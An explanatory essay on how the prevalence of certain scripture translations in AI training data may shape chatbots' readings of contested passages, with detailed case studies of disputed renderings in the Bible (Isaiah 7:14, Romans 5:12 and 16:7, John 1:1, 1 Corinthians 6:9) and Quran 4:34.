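# How the most common translations in training data shape AI models' readings of contested texts

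## What it would mean for a model to inherit a translation's reading

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about scripture. Many of those people read scripture in translation, and for some passages translators disagree about a single word on which a doctrine or a rule of conduct depends. A few translations circulate in far more copies than the others, so their wording appears far more often in the text a model learns from. When a user asks about a passage without naming a translation, the model may then present the most common translation's reading as what the passage means.

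Many people are exposed to this. In October 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of religious requests to ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026. It put them at about 70 million a week, of which about 22 million concerned the study of religious texts. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that 45% of the requests were about Islam, 34% about Christianity, 4% about Hinduism, 2% about Judaism and 1% about Buddhism. Nearly half of those about Christianity concerned Bible passages, or a little under 12 million a week. OpenAI's researchers wrote that people ask for explanations of difficult passages and for relevant commentaries, and these are the requests where a choice between readings matters most.

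The shares measure topics, not the faith of the people asking. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some users may be trying to learn about a religion other than their own. The counts also depend on how OpenAI sorts messages. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* how the company recognises requests about minority faiths.

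### One word, two heirs

An ordinary word shows the problem better than a sacred one. Suppose an Italian man writes in his will, "Lascio la casa a mio nipote." *Nipote* is the everyday Italian word for both a nephew and a grandson. English has no everyday word that covers both, so a translator writes either "I leave the house to my nephew" or "I leave the house to my grandson". If the man had one of each, either translation settles who gets the house, which the Italian sentence alone leaves open.

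An English reader of "I leave the house to my nephew" can't tell that the Italian word could also mean "grandson", so that a grandson might have a claim. Even a lawyer who studied the sentence closely, but knew no Italian, would have no reason to ask which relative was meant.

The *source text* is the passage in its original language, here the Italian sentence. A *rendering* is a particular translation's wording of it, here "nephew". A *reading* is an account of what the passage means, here that the man's sibling's son inherits. A rendering usually brings a reading with it, but someone who has seen a good footnote can see "nephew" on the page and still think the man meant his grandson.

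The translator could have kept the question open, but each way of doing so has a drawback. "Kinsman" includes cousins and uncles, whom the Italian word excludes. "My nephew or grandson" makes the man sound undecided. A footnote can explain the ambiguity, but people often copy sentences on the web without their footnotes.

Choosing is often correct. If the parish records show that the man had no grandchildren, then "nephew" is right. The cases of interest are *contested texts*, passages where people who know all the evidence still disagree and where doctrine or practice depends on the answer. Isaiah 7:14, where English Bibles divide between "virgin" and "young woman", is probably the best-known example.

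A *commentary tradition*, a body of explanation handed down in a community, can also settle a reading in advance. If the man's family has told its children for five generations that the nephew was the heir, those children will already believe that he got the house when they first see the will, even if they read it in Italian.

Critics of religious chatbots usually raise a different error, misquotation. The Economist article *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* warns that homilies written with AI may misquote scripture, which anyone with the book can catch. An assistant that accurately quotes "nephew" from a respected translation passes that check and still leaves the user unaware of the reading "grandson". The same article observes that wrestling with original texts is essential to the practice of Judaism, among other faiths. For such a community, not learning that a reading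 is contested may matter as much as getting a wrong answer.

### How a model comes by its wording

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the model processes the *pretraining corpus*, a collection of text that for large models runs to trillions of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did come next.

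Frequency could matter because an ideal predictor reproduces the proportions of its corpus. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the corpus contains the will in English 100 times, 95 times with "nephew" and 5 times with "grandson", and the model gives "nephew" the probability *p* and "grandson" the rest. Its average penalty is −(0.95 log *p* + 0.05 log(1 − *p*)), which is smallest when *p* is 0.95, the proportion of copies with "nephew".

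The output also depends on how the model picks each word. If it always picks the most likely one, it will write "nephew" every time, and the 5% will disappear, so a strong majority in the corpus becomes unanimity in the output. If it picks with some randomness, it will occasionally write "grandson".

Real models differ importantly from this sketch because their training data contains the will's wording in many settings, including discussions of the wording itself. One encyclopedia article on the dispute over *nipote* contains both renderings and the reason for the disagreement. A model trained on that article as well as the 95 copies may complete the quotation with "nephew" but describe both claims when a user asks who inherited.

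After pretraining, the developer trains the text predictor further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves like an assistant. During this stage, called *post-training*, a model picks up habits such as hedging or mentioning several sides. Christianity Today wrote in 2023 that any ChatGPT answer depends on both the pretraining data and the human feedback used in fine-tuning, and that the internet text in that data includes pro-Christian writing as well as critical or anti-Christian writing.

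Two other things can shape an answer without changing the model. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the company running an assistant places before the conversation. A Bible-study app could use one to require a particular translation. *Retrieval* means that the software looks up documents when a question arrives and the model bases its answer on them. It might find the footnote about the grandson, or it might equally find ten pages that all have "nephew", since a search engine draws on much the same web as the corpus did.

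### Four links

The hypothesis that models inherit a translation's reading is really a chain of four claims:

1. Some translations and commentaries are much more frequent than others in the pretraining corpus.
2. The model learns the wording of the frequent ones best.
3. That wording carries a reading into the model's answers, including answers to users who asked what a passage means and never asked for a quotation.
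4. The reading survives post-training and retrieval, and it reaches the user unmarked, with no sign that another reading exists.

Any link could fail while the others hold, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can establish the first link by counting, at least where a developer has published its corpus. The leading commercial models have private corpora, so researchers have to infer from similar public collections. The imbalance can be so extreme that, in some small languages, Bible sites supply much of the available text.

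Recall tests address the second link. A researcher gives the model the opening words of a verse and sees which translation's wording follows. Researchers call it *memorisation* when a model can reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. Recall tests are easy to run and their results are fairly clear, but they don't test the third link, because a model might recite a verse in one translation and explain it by another, as many people can.

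The third link looks like the hardest to establish. The cleanest experiment would be to train two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how often each rendering occurs, then ask both who got the house. That takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly run such experiments on small models. A test that needs less compute is to give a model the source text and ask for a fresh translation. This test is vulnerable to *contamination*, where the training data already contain answers to the test, in this case existing translations of the passage. A "fresh" translation with "nephew" in it may just be recalled from one of them. One way round this is to put *nipote* into a sentence nobody has written before and see whether the model still tends to translate it as "nephew".

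Evidence on the fourth link comes from watching deployed assistants, ideally by comparing the same model before and after post-training, and with web search on and off, because the final answer alone cannot show where its reading came from. The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, faced this difficulty when it scored seven AI platforms on religious questions. DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity broadly guided readers towards Christian faith, while Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Meta's Llama broadly guided them away from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o treated the different traditions roughly equally. The Coalition argued that because the platforms have similar technology and training data, the gaps must come from decisions by "Alignment Teams", the staff who shape a model's behaviour after pretraining.

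The network offered this as a surmise and had not measured anyone's training data. Perplexity also builds its answers from web searches, so retrieval could explain its high score without any work by an alignment team. The models tested have since been replaced. If the surmise is right, it counts against a strong version of the chain, because models trained on similar corpora would have given very different answers, with post-training overriding whatever the corpus favoured. This may apply less to single words. A developer is likely to have thought hard about how its assistant should answer "Does God exist?" and much less likely to have a policy on one disputed noun in one verse. Post-training therefore seems more likely to leave a model's default reading of such a noun unchanged.

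The word "unmarked" in the fourth link matters because an assistant can give a reading with or without saying that it is disputed. An assistant's *interpretive default* is the reading it gives when a user names no translation, tradition or scholar. Every assistant needs one, so having one is not a fault. An assistant that replies "The house went to the nephew" and one that replies "Most English versions have 'nephew', though the Italian word also covers a grandson" share the same default, but only the first hides the dispute. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in The Christian Post, wrote that "AI is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". A reply like the first still arbitrates between readings, whether or not anyone at the company meant it to.

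This worry differs from the one most religious leaders have voiced. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* cites an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV argued that technology takes on the "characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". If models inherit a translation's reading, that list should also include the translators, many of them long dead, and everyone who later copied their work onto a website.

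### Three majorities

A contested text can have at least three majority readings, which are easy to confuse: the one most frequent in text, the one most believers hold, and the one most specialists hold. A natural defence of a model's default reading, that it gives the majority view, could refer to any of these.

How often a reading appears in training data can differ from how much support it has among religious communities or specialists. An old translation whose copyright has lapsed is free to copy, so it is common online whatever people now think of it. A community of many millions may hear its scripture read aloud and write little about it online, or write in a language that the corpus barely covers. Specialists may have changed their minds forty years ago in paywalled journals. The figures in the table below are all invented. Each passage has two possible readings, A and B, and the percentages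 show the support for A.

| Invented passage | Copies in the corpus | Believers | Specialists | What it suggests if a model answers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage K | 90% | 80% | 85% | Nothing about the source of the answer |
| Passage L | 90% | 80% | 30% | The model is not following specialists |
| Passage M | 90% | 25% | 85% | The model is not following believers |
| Passage N | 90% | 25% | 30% | Frequency in text is the likeliest source |

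Passages like K can't show whether a model follows expert opinion or echoes the most common wording, because both would lead to the same answer. Passages like N can help distinguish the two, but someone could still object that post-training put reading A into the model, so researchers also need to compare the same model before and after post-training.

The two human columns are also harder to fill in than they look in the table. Which reading most believers hold depends on whom one counts. Jews and Christians share the Hebrew Bible, but Christians are far more numerous, so a head count would settle nearly every disagreement between the two in the Christians' favor, whatever the Hebrew says. A *minority scholarly reading* is one that fewer specialists defend in specialist publications than defend its main rival. Polls of specialists are rare, so people estimate this from commentaries and review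 articles.

The phrase "most scholars agree" can be frequent in a corpus because popular websites often use it and often copy it from one another. An assistant that tells a user "most scholars agree" on reading A of Passage N would be presenting the reading found in most copies as the one most specialists hold.

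## Bible passages whose translation settles a doctrine

Real disputes rarely come with percentages like those given for the invented passages, but five from the Christian Bible are documented well enough to show which majorities disagree. Most English versions translate Isaiah 7:14 in a way that most specialists in Hebrew reject. Readers of the Latin Bible were in a similar position with Romans 5:12 for about a thousand years. Most specialists now support the common English wording of Romans 16:7 and John 1:1. The rival rendering of Romans 16:7 appeals mainly to conservative evangelicals, and that of John 1:1 is associated with Jehovah's Witnesses. It is hard to say what most specialists think about 1 Corinthians 6:9.

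Without polls, a claim about what "most specialists" think has to rest on what commentators report about their own field. Such a report is more credible from someone who disagrees with the majority. For example, Ng (2020), in *Was Junia(s) in Rom 16:7 a Female Apostle?*, grants that a consensus exists and then argues against it.

### Isaiah 7:14: "virgin" or "young woman"

Around 730 BC, hostile neighbours threatened the kingdom of Judah. The prophet Isaiah offered its king, Ahaz, a sign: an *almah* would have a son named Immanuel, and before the boy could tell right from wrong, the lands of Judah's enemies would lie in ruins. Some centuries later, the Jewish translators of the Septuagint, a Greek version of the Hebrew scriptures, translated *almah* as *parthenos*, the usual Greek word for a virgin. Matthew's Gospel follows the Greek and presents Mary's pregnancy as the fulfilment of Isaiah's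 words.

Matthew and Luke both affirm the virgin birth directly, and Luke does so without quoting Isaiah's prophecy, so belief in it doesn't depend on the meaning of the Hebrew noun. But the noun's meaning does determine whether Isaiah predicted the virgin birth, and therefore whether Matthew understood him, which matters a great deal to a church that teaches that the Bible has no errors.

GetReligion's *Want to see scholars fight?* (2020) found "virgin" in Isaiah 7:14 in 38 English versions on BibleGateway and "young woman" in 16. The King James Version (KJV) of 1611 and the New International Version (NIV) have "virgin". The Revised Standard Version (RSV), its successor the NRSV, and the New English Bible have "young woman".

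The case for translating *almah* in Isaiah 7:14 as "young woman" rests first on vocabulary. Godfrey Driver, a former Oxford professor of Semitic philology who helped direct the New English Bible, held that Hebrew has another word for a virgin, *betulah*, and that *almah* means a marriageable adult. Time magazine sent his explanation to a reader who had complained in 1970, and IBRI, an American evangelical institute, reproduces the exchange. The translators of the NET Bible, in a note quoted by the blog Psephizo, accept that an *almah* may be a virgin, as Rebekah is in Genesis 24:43, but not that the word itself implies virginity. The verb also matters, because if the woman was already pregnant when Isaiah spoke, the sign concerned a child of Ahaz's own time. *The Interpretation of Isaiah 7:14* (1974) compares the New English Bible's "is with child" with the RSV's "shall conceive".

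La Vista Church of Christ's *Is “virgin” really the best translation in Isaiah 7:14?* gives the three main arguments for "virgin". First, the word would fit every passage where *almah* occurs. Second, an ordinary birth would be no sign, because young women have sons all the time. Third, Jewish translators chose *parthenos* before Christianity existed.

"Virgin" would fit every use of *almah*, the Hebrew word in Isaiah 7:14, but so would a more general word, so the fit shows only that "virgin" is possible. The argument that the sign had to be a miracle assumes that the birth itself was the sign. Burke, in *Did Isaiah really predict the Virgin birth?*, describes a reading in which the boy's age marked how long Ahaz had to wait. The Septuagint's *parthenos* is stronger evidence for "virgin", because its translators had no Christian doctrine to protect. But the Septuagint also calls Dinah a *parthenos*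 in Genesis 34:3, just after a man has raped her, so the Greek word may also have been broader than "virgin".

Some Christians have also treated the Greek version, the Septuagint, as authoritative in its own right. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Augustine protested that Jerome was slighting the Septuagint when he translated the Old Testament into Latin from the Hebrew. A reader who agrees with Augustine could accept everything Driver wrote about *almah* and still prefer "virgin" in the translation.

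Christians and Jews have disputed the translation of Isaiah 7:14 since at least the second century, when the Christian writer Justin Martyr wrote a dialogue in which a Jewish character, Trypho, insists on "young woman". English-speaking Protestants took up the dispute in earnest in 1952, when the RSV's Old Testament appeared with "young woman" in the text and "virgin" in a footnote. According to Beegle, in *Virgin or Young Woman?*, many articles then accused the translators of denying the virgin birth. Watt, reviewing Peter Thuesen's history of the controversy, recounts that a Baptist minister publicly burned one of the pages, an Air Force Reserve manual warned recruits against the translation, and legislators in Michigan denounced it as a threat to national security. The fundamentalist preacher McIntire attacked the rendering in a press statement. When a Washington Post reporter asked Luther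 Weigle, who chaired the translation committee, about the charge, Weigle said the committee had used "young woman" because "that's what the Hebrew means".

Catholic bishops were slower to accept "young woman" in Isaiah 7:14. They refused it when their translators wanted it in the New American Bible of 1970, but the 2011 revision uses it. Burke quotes Richard Sklba, a bishop on the review team, who saw no conflict because Isaiah stressed that the mother was young and Matthew that she was a virgin.

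Many evangelicals had meanwhile decided to make their own Bibles. Christianity Today argued for one in 1968, partly because it thought the RSV showed the influence of scholars who doubted that prophets could predict the future. Evangelical scholars went on to produce the NIV, which has "virgin". Its revisers kept the word in the spring of 2011, when the Catholic revision dropped it. So part of the majority of 38 to 16 comes from churches that wanted a Bible with the older reading, which makes the count weak evidence of what Hebraists think. They seem to favour "young woman" by a wide margin.

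### Romans 5:12: "in whom" or "because"

Paul writes in his letter to the Romans that sin entered the world through one man, Adam, and death through sin, and that death spread to everyone *eph' hō* all sinned. Word for word, the Greek phrase is "upon which" or "upon whom". The Latin Bible has *in quo*, "in whom" or "in which", and the Catholic Douay-Rheims version follows it with "in whom all have sinned". The KJV has "for that all have sinned", and the NIV and the English Standard Version (ESV) have "because all sinned".

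Augustine, who knew little Greek and worked mostly from Latin, considered whether *quo* referred to Adam's sin or to Adam himself. He chose Adam because the Greek word for "sin" is feminine and the pronoun is not. On his reading, everyone sinned *in* Adam, and a newborn who has done nothing already shares the guilt. This became the Western doctrine of original sin. Herbert Haag, a Catholic scholar quoted by the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2020), writes that nobody in the Latin church contested the reading for about a thousand years, until humanists such as Erasmus went back to the Greek.

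The grammatical objections to reading *eph' hō* in Romans 5:12 as "in whom", meaning in Adam, are strong. The Jesuit scholar Joseph Fitzmyer argues that "one man" is too far back in the sentence to be the pronoun's natural antecedent, a point Chris W. Lee repeats in a passage on Scriptural Mormonism (2022). Paul could also have written "in Adam" plainly with the preposition *en*, as he does in 1 Corinthians 15:22. Elsewhere, as in 2 Corinthians 5:4, he uses *eph' hō* as an idiom that doesn't refer to a particular noun. Bar's *In Whom All Sinned?* compares Augustine's question about what the pronoun refers to with asking what the word "however" refers to.

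Most commentators and translators now take the Greek phrase *eph' hō* in Romans 5:12 as "because", according to a commentary by Frank Matera that Scriptural Mormonism (2023) quotes. Fitzmyer (1993), in *The Consecutive Meaning of EΦ' Ω in Romans 5.12*, proposed "with the result that", which would make sin a result of death's existing hold on people rather than the reason they die. Thomas Schreiner's 1998 commentary takes a similar view. Christ Over All's *Original Sin and Original Death* summarizes it as the claim that Adam left everyone spiritually dead and that their sins express that death.

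Augustine's doctrine of original sin has better support than his reading of the grammar in Romans 5:12. Between verses 15 and 19, Paul repeatedly traces death and condemnation to one man's trespass. "Because all sinned" doesn't specify when they sinned, so a theologian whose Bible says "because" can still hold that everyone sinned when Adam did. The Latin phrase *in quo* ("in whom") also can't explain the doctrine's whole history, because some Greek fathers, whose text didn't contain it, wrote in similar terms.

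In medieval Western Europe, the most copied translation of the passage agreed with the most widely held belief, but present-day specialists reject that translation. Modern English versions have largely adopted the specialists' wording. Many of the churches that use them still teach original sin, even without the older wording that once supported it.

### Romans 16:7: Junia or Junias, "among" or "to"

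Near the end of the same letter, Paul greets Andronicus and a companion called *Iounian*, a form that could be a man's or a woman's name. He describes the pair as *episēmoi en tois apostolois*, which means either "prominent among the apostles" or "well known to the apostles". If the companion was a woman and *en* means "among", Paul recognised a female apostle, and churches that bar women from the ministry have to explain that precedent. In 1977 Bernadette Brooten used it to argue that the Catholic Church should ordain women.

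*Iounian* is the object of its sentence, and in that form its ending doesn't show whether the person is a man or a woman. The oldest manuscripts have no accents. An acute accent on the second *i* fits the woman's name Junia, while a circumflex on the *a* gives a man's name, Junias, supposedly short for Junianus. Junia occurs more than 250 times in Latin inscriptions from Rome, and nobody has found Junias in any. Scribes who later added accents wrote the acute. For the first thousand years, nearly every commentator thought the person was a woman, including John Chrysostom, a fourth-century native speaker of Greek, who marvelled that she deserved the title of apostle.

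Junia, whom Paul greets in Romans 16:7, gradually came to be read as a man. Giles of Rome referred to Andronicus and Junia as "honorable men" in the thirteenth century, and Martin Luther gave Junia's name a masculine article in his German New Testament of 1522. The KJV had Junia, but the Revised Version of 1881 changed it to Junias. From 1927 the standard scholarly edition of the Greek text printed the name with a circumflex, which marks it as masculine. The RSV called the pair "men of note among the apostles", though the Greek has no word for "men".

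Eldon Epp traced this history in *Junia: The First Woman Apostle* (2005). In a review of the book titled *Junia*, Hicks (2006) recounts how the United Bible Societies' Greek edition once gave the masculine form of the name its top confidence rating and cited unaccented manuscripts in support. Bruce Metzger, a member of the edition's committee, recorded that some members thought a woman was unlikely to have been among the apostles. The edition switched to the feminine accent in 1998, the NIV had "Junia" by 2011, and the Luther Bible followed in 2017. For much of the twentieth century, therefore, readers of the KJV were closer to the present consensus than readers of the newer RSV.

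Ng is among the few who still argue that *Iounian* in Romans 16:7 is a man's name. She builds on Al Wolters's 2008 proposal that it could come from *Yehunni*, a Hebrew man's name whose Greek form would take the same acute accent as Junia. She adds that the two people named in the verse were Jews and that a database of ancient Jewish names has no other first-century woman called Junia. Critics answer that the proposed Greek form also appears nowhere else. Ng replies that many Hebrew names survive only once in Greek. That is fair, but her reading still relies on a possible name, while Junia was a common one.

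Once scholars had nearly settled that Junia was a woman, they debated whether Paul was calling her an apostle. In *Was Junia Really an Apostle?* (2001), Michael Burer and Daniel Wallace compared other Greek texts that use *episēmos* to describe a person in relation to a group. They found that when the group is in the genitive ("of the apostles"), the person normally belongs to it. When the group is in the dative, with or without *en*, the person is normally known to the group but not part of it. Paul used *en* and the dative, so they concluded that the apostles merely knew Junia well.

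Epp, Richard Bauckham and Linda Belleville replied by disputing many of the parallels. They also pointed out that Greek has a more obvious way to express "known by" and that ancient Greek-speaking readers such as Chrysostom had understood "among". Burer (2015), in *ἘΠΙΣΗΜΟΙ ἘΝ ΤΟΙΣ ἈΠΟΣΤΟΛΟΙΣ In Rom 16:7*, replied with 71 new texts that have the genitive and 36 that have *en* with the dative. All but one of the 36 match the grammar of Paul's phrase exactly. These counts support Burer only if he has read the texts correctly, and a later evangelical paper, *Revisiting Junia’s Alleged Apostleship (Rom 16:7)*, re-examined the parallels, found that he and Wallace had misread several, and concluded that the grammar favours "among".

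Lin (2020), in *Junia*, argues that Paul would hardly have recommended Junia as esteemed by the apostles, because elsewhere he makes a point of not needing other people's approval. Ng answers that Paul appeals to the recognition of the leaders in Jerusalem in Galatians 2:9. She also reports David Huttar's finding that Origen, writing before Chrysostom, thought "known to the apostles" the more likely sense. This finding weakens the argument from ancient readers but does not reverse it.

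*Junia, a Female Apostle* (Preato, 2019) lists 83 translations of Romans 16:7 that use "among" or an equivalent, and only seven that use "to", "by" or "in the eyes of". The seven include the ESV, the NET Bible and the 2017 Christian Standard Bible, all popular with evangelicals. Preato writes for an organisation that campaigns for women's ministry, and he puts the Christian Standard Bible in both lists, but the imbalance is still clear. *Revisiting Junia's Alleged Apostleship (Rom 16:7)* calls Junia's sex "virtually settled". "Among" is the majority view, though a minority still disputes it.

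Even the translation "among the apostles" leaves open what sort of apostle Junia was, since Paul also uses "apostle" for messengers sent by a local church. Harding (2025), in *Female Apostleship in Romans 16:7*, rejects the idea of a female apostle partly because he thinks it would conflict with the rest of scripture. Greek parallels, however many, are unlikely to settle the question for a reader who already accepts that premise.

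### John 1:1: "God" or "a god"

In the opening of John's Gospel, the Word (Greek *logos*) is with God, and the next clause is *kai theos ēn ho logos*. The KJV and most later versions translate this as "and the Word was God". The New World Translation, which the Watch Tower Society publishes for Jehovah's Witnesses, has "the Word was a god". Most churches treat the clause as a main support for Christ's full divinity and so for the Trinity. Witnesses believe that Christ is the highest of God's creatures, and a Watch Tower book quoted by Central Seminary explains "god" in this verse as "mighty one".

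Greek has a word for "the" but none for "a". In the last clause of John 1:1, *logos* ("Word") has the article, which marks it as the subject, and *theos* ("God") has none. *Theos* might be definite, making the Word the same God as in the previous clause. It might be indefinite, making the Word one god among several. Or it might describe the Word's nature, as "gold" describes the ring in "the ring is gold".

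In 1933, Ernest Colwell published a rule that definite predicate nouns placed before the verb usually lack the article. This doesn't mean that predicate nouns without the article there are usually definite, just as most doctors owning a thermometer doesn't mean that most thermometer owners are doctors. Many defenders of "God" have nevertheless relied on the rule to infer that *theos*, which lacks the article, is definite. *A Grammatical Analysis of John 1,1* (Caragounis and Van der Watt, 2008) faults the rule's wording as well as its misuse, and concludes that *theos* here is not definite.

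In a 1973 Journal of Biblical Literature paper that most readers agree changed the discussion, Philip Harner compared the clause with others that John could have written. If both nouns had the definite article, the Word and God would have been interchangeable. John could have clearly written "a god" by putting *theos* after the verb without the article. Instead, he put it before the verb without the article, and Harner found that nouns used this way mainly describe the subject's nature. Harner suggested the translation "the Word had the same nature as God", as quoted by Jews for Judaism.

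Groups that agree on little else cite Harner. Jews for Judaism, which opposes Christian missions to Jews, quotes him against the Trinity. The Watchtower Online Library quotes his denial that *theos* is definite and lists verses in Mark and John where other translators put "a" before a noun in the same position. In the KJV's Mark 6:49, for example, the disciples take Jesus for "a spirit".

That list is the Witnesses' best argument, because the pattern is real. English needs "a" in such verses because there can be many spirits. Whether *theos* works the same way for a writer who believed in one God depends on his theology, which can't be determined from a missing article. The Theopolis Institute, following Arthur Wainwright, makes a common reply: *theos* also lacks the article in verses 6, 12, 13 and 18, where nobody reads it as "a god". This shows that a missing article doesn't always mean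 "a", but the reply is weaker than it looks because *theos* isn't a predicate before the verb in any of those verses.

Caragounis and Van der Watt allow that "a god" is possible Greek in John 1:1, but call the arguments for it "not strong at all". Because the New World Translation is inconsistent, they suspect that theology or context guided its translators. Most specialists would probably agree. They also tend to read "the Word was God" as a statement about the Word's nature, but an English reader may well take it to mean that the Word and the Father are the same person, which the doctrine of the Trinity denies. Neither James Moffatt's "the Logos was divine" nor the New English Bible's "what God was, the Word was" has displaced the KJV's wording.

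### 1 Corinthians 6:9: *malakoi* and *arsenokoitai*

Paul includes *malakoi* and *arsenokoitai* in a list of people who will not inherit the kingdom of God. *Malakos* is an everyday adjective meaning "soft". *Arsenokoitēs* joins the words for "male" and "bed", and no earlier use of it survives. Churches that debate same-sex relationships often cite the verse because it seems to identify who is in danger of losing salvation.

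In the sixteenth century, William Tyndale translated *arsenokoitai* as "abusers of themselves with mankind". The KJV kept his phrase and translated *malakoi* as "effeminate". Baptist News Global lists other translations of *arsenokoitai*, from "buggerers" in the Geneva Bible of 1587 to "the brutal" in Daniel Mace's New Testament of 1729. The RSV New Testament of 1946 used one word, "homosexuals", for both Greek words. Canyonwalker Connections' *How and When the Word Homosexual Was First Introduced into the Bible*, an account by an advocate of gay inclusion that draws on archive research, attributes the choice to the limited understanding of homosexuality at the time.

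The RSV's revisers changed the word to "sexual perverts" in 1971, as Grace Evangelical Society recounts. The 1989 NRSV went back to translating the two Greek words separately, as "male prostitutes" and "sodomites". Its 2021 update translates *arsenokoitai* as "men who engage in illicit sex" and notes that the Greek is unclear, which a critic in The Aquila Report disputed.

The question of whom Paul meant gets confused here with the question of whether "homosexuals" is a good English word for them. The traditional case about whom he meant rests on Leviticus. The Greek text of its laws against a man lying with a man has *arsēn* and *koitē* close together, so a Jewish writer who used the compound *arsenokoitai* very likely had those laws in mind. The standard lexicon of New Testament Greek, which The Gospel Coalition cites against the NRSV's revisers, defines *malakoi* as the passive partners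 in sex between men. Commentators who accept this definition take *malakoi* and *arsenokoitai* to mean the passive and active partners.

Carden (2012) denies that scholars have reached a consensus. He argues that *malakos* does not by itself refer to sex between men, and that many of the later uses of *arsenokoitēs* only quote Paul. Other sceptics suggest that Paul had prostitution or exploitation in mind. They also warn against inferring a word's meaning from its parts, since "understand" does not mean "stand under". That warning applies less to a newly coined word, because its meaning has had no time to drift.

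The English word "homosexuals" is harder to defend because it includes women and people who have never had sex, whereas *arsenokoitai* refers to males and, on the traditional reading, to what they do. Grace Evangelical Society objects that earlier versions meant the same thing in other words. But Tyndale's phrase describes conduct, as do several recent conservative renderings, including the ESV's "men who practice homosexuality" and the 2011 NIV's "men who have sex with men". Translators can therefore hold the traditional view of Paul's meaning and still drop the RSV's word. The reference works lean towards reading *arsenokoitai* as referring to sex between men in general, though a sizeable group of scholars think the evidence is too thin or the meaning narrower.

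### Renderings and specialist opinion

| Passage | Common English rendering | Rival rendering | Where specialists stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaiah 7:14, *almah* | "virgin" (KJV, NIV, ESV) | "young woman" (RSV, NRSV, New English Bible, 2011 New American Bible) | Most favour "young woman" |
| Romans 5:12, *eph' hō* | "because" (NIV, ESV; KJV "for that") | "in whom" (Latin Bible, Douay-Rheims) | Most favour "because"; a minority favours "with the result that"; few defend "in whom" |
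| Romans 16:7, the name | "Junia" (KJV, NRSV, 2011 NIV, ESV) | "Junias" (Revised Version, RSV) | Nearly all favour "Junia"; most favoured "Junias" until late in the twentieth century |
| Romans 16:7, *en* | "among the apostles" (KJV, NRSV, NIV) | "to the apostles" (ESV, NET Bible) | Most favour "among"; an active minority favours "to" |
| John 1:1, *theos* | "God" (KJV, NIV, ESV) | "a god" (New World Translation) | Few defend "a god"; many take "God" as describing the Word's nature |
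| 1 Corinthians 6:9, *malakoi* and *arsenokoitai* | No single wording; most versions refer to sex between men (2011 NIV, ESV) | "male prostitutes" and "men who engage in illicit sex" (updated NRSV) | Divided, with reference works leaning towards sex between men; "homosexuals" (1946 RSV) is hard to defend as a translation |

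## Quran passages whose translation settles a doctrine or a law

A congregation that reads from the NIV regards it as the Bible, but most Muslims would not call an English Quran the Quran. They believe God revealed it to Muhammad in Arabic, so the Arabic wording is itself scripture, and a translation can only be someone's account of what it means. Khaleel Mohammed (2005), in *Assessing English Translations of the Qur'an*, describes translations as tools for studying the Arabic, though fewer than one Muslim in five speaks it. According to an early doctrine, nobody can imitate the beauty of the Quran's Arabic. *That Which Gets Lost in Translation* (2003) gives this doctrine as the reason English versions have titles like *The Koran Interpreted*.

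In 1908 the Syrian jurist Rashid Rida issued a fatwa, or legal opinion, against translating the Quran. Sardar (2013) lists his objections: a translation gives one person's understanding, may turn a metaphor into a literal statement, and loses the rhyme and diction. Saudi scholars approved translation in a 1985 fatwa, provided that translators claim to translate only "the meanings". For example, when the King Fahd Complex, the state Quran press in Medina, reissued Muhammad Hamidullah's French translation in 1989, it added "a translation of its meanings" to the title (Yakubovych 2024, *The Kingdom and the Qur’an*). Readers can tell from such a title that the book is an interpretation, but not which words another translator would have chosen differently.

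To interpret the Quran, Muslims have traditionally turned to commentary, called *tafsir*. A tafsir usually goes verse by verse, explaining rare words, describing the events behind a verse and citing *hadith*, reports of what the Prophet said and did. It often also gives the opinions of several earlier authorities, while a translation without notes has room for only one.

Some verses hardly make sense unless the translator adds context. Yusuf Ali's English version of 8:5 begins "Just as thy Lord ordered thee out of thy house in truth", but the verse doesn't include the other half of the comparison. Helmi Nasr's Portuguese version adds that some believers disliked how the spoils of battle were shared out, just as some had disliked marching out to fight.

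### Quran 4:34: "beat them" or "go away from them"

Quran 4:34 sets out three steps for husbands who fear *nushuz* (translated as "ill-conduct", "arrogance" or "rebellion") from their wives. The first is to admonish them, and the second is to stay away from their beds. The third is the imperative *idribuhunna*, from *daraba*, the ordinary Arabic verb for hitting, with "them" attached as its object.

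| Translation | Third step |
|---|---|
| Abdullah Yusuf Ali (1934) | "beat them (lightly)" |
| Saheeh International (1997) | "strike them" |
| Muhammad Abdel Haleem (2004) | "hit them" |
| Laleh Bakhtiar (2007) | "go away from them" |
| Mustafa Khattab, *The Clear Quran* (2016) | "discipline them (gently)" |
| Saheeh International (2019 edition) | "strike them [lightly]" |

The Arabic has no word for "lightly" or "gently". Those additions reflect the strict conditions that commentators and jurists attached to the third step. They said a husband must not hit the face, leave a mark or cause lasting pain, and must stop if his wife changes her ways. Some allowed nothing heavier than a tooth-cleaning twig. One group of jurists let a wife ask a judge to annul the marriage if her husband abused her without just cause. Jurists based these limits mainly on the example of the Prophet, who according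 to tradition never hit a wife and criticised men who did.

"Hit them" is therefore closer to the Arabic, and "beat them (lightly)" is closer to the law Muslims derived from it. Someone reading only Abdel Haleem's verse wouldn't know that the limits exist, while someone reading Yusuf Ali's would know there is a limit but could easily mistake this legal restriction for the translator's advice.

Saheeh International, the work of three American converts living in Jeddah, has moved from one approach to the other. Yakubovych compared its 1997 edition with one from 2019. The 1997 footnote forbids hitting the face or causing injury. The 2019 edition adds "[lightly]" to the verse, and its footnote describes the measure as "more psychological than physical". He suggests that the translators were responding to the post-2001 debate about violence in Islam. Both wordings remain online under the Saheeh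 International name. Quran.is has the older one, in *4. Surah An-Nisa, Verse 34*, and Quran4Ever has the newer.

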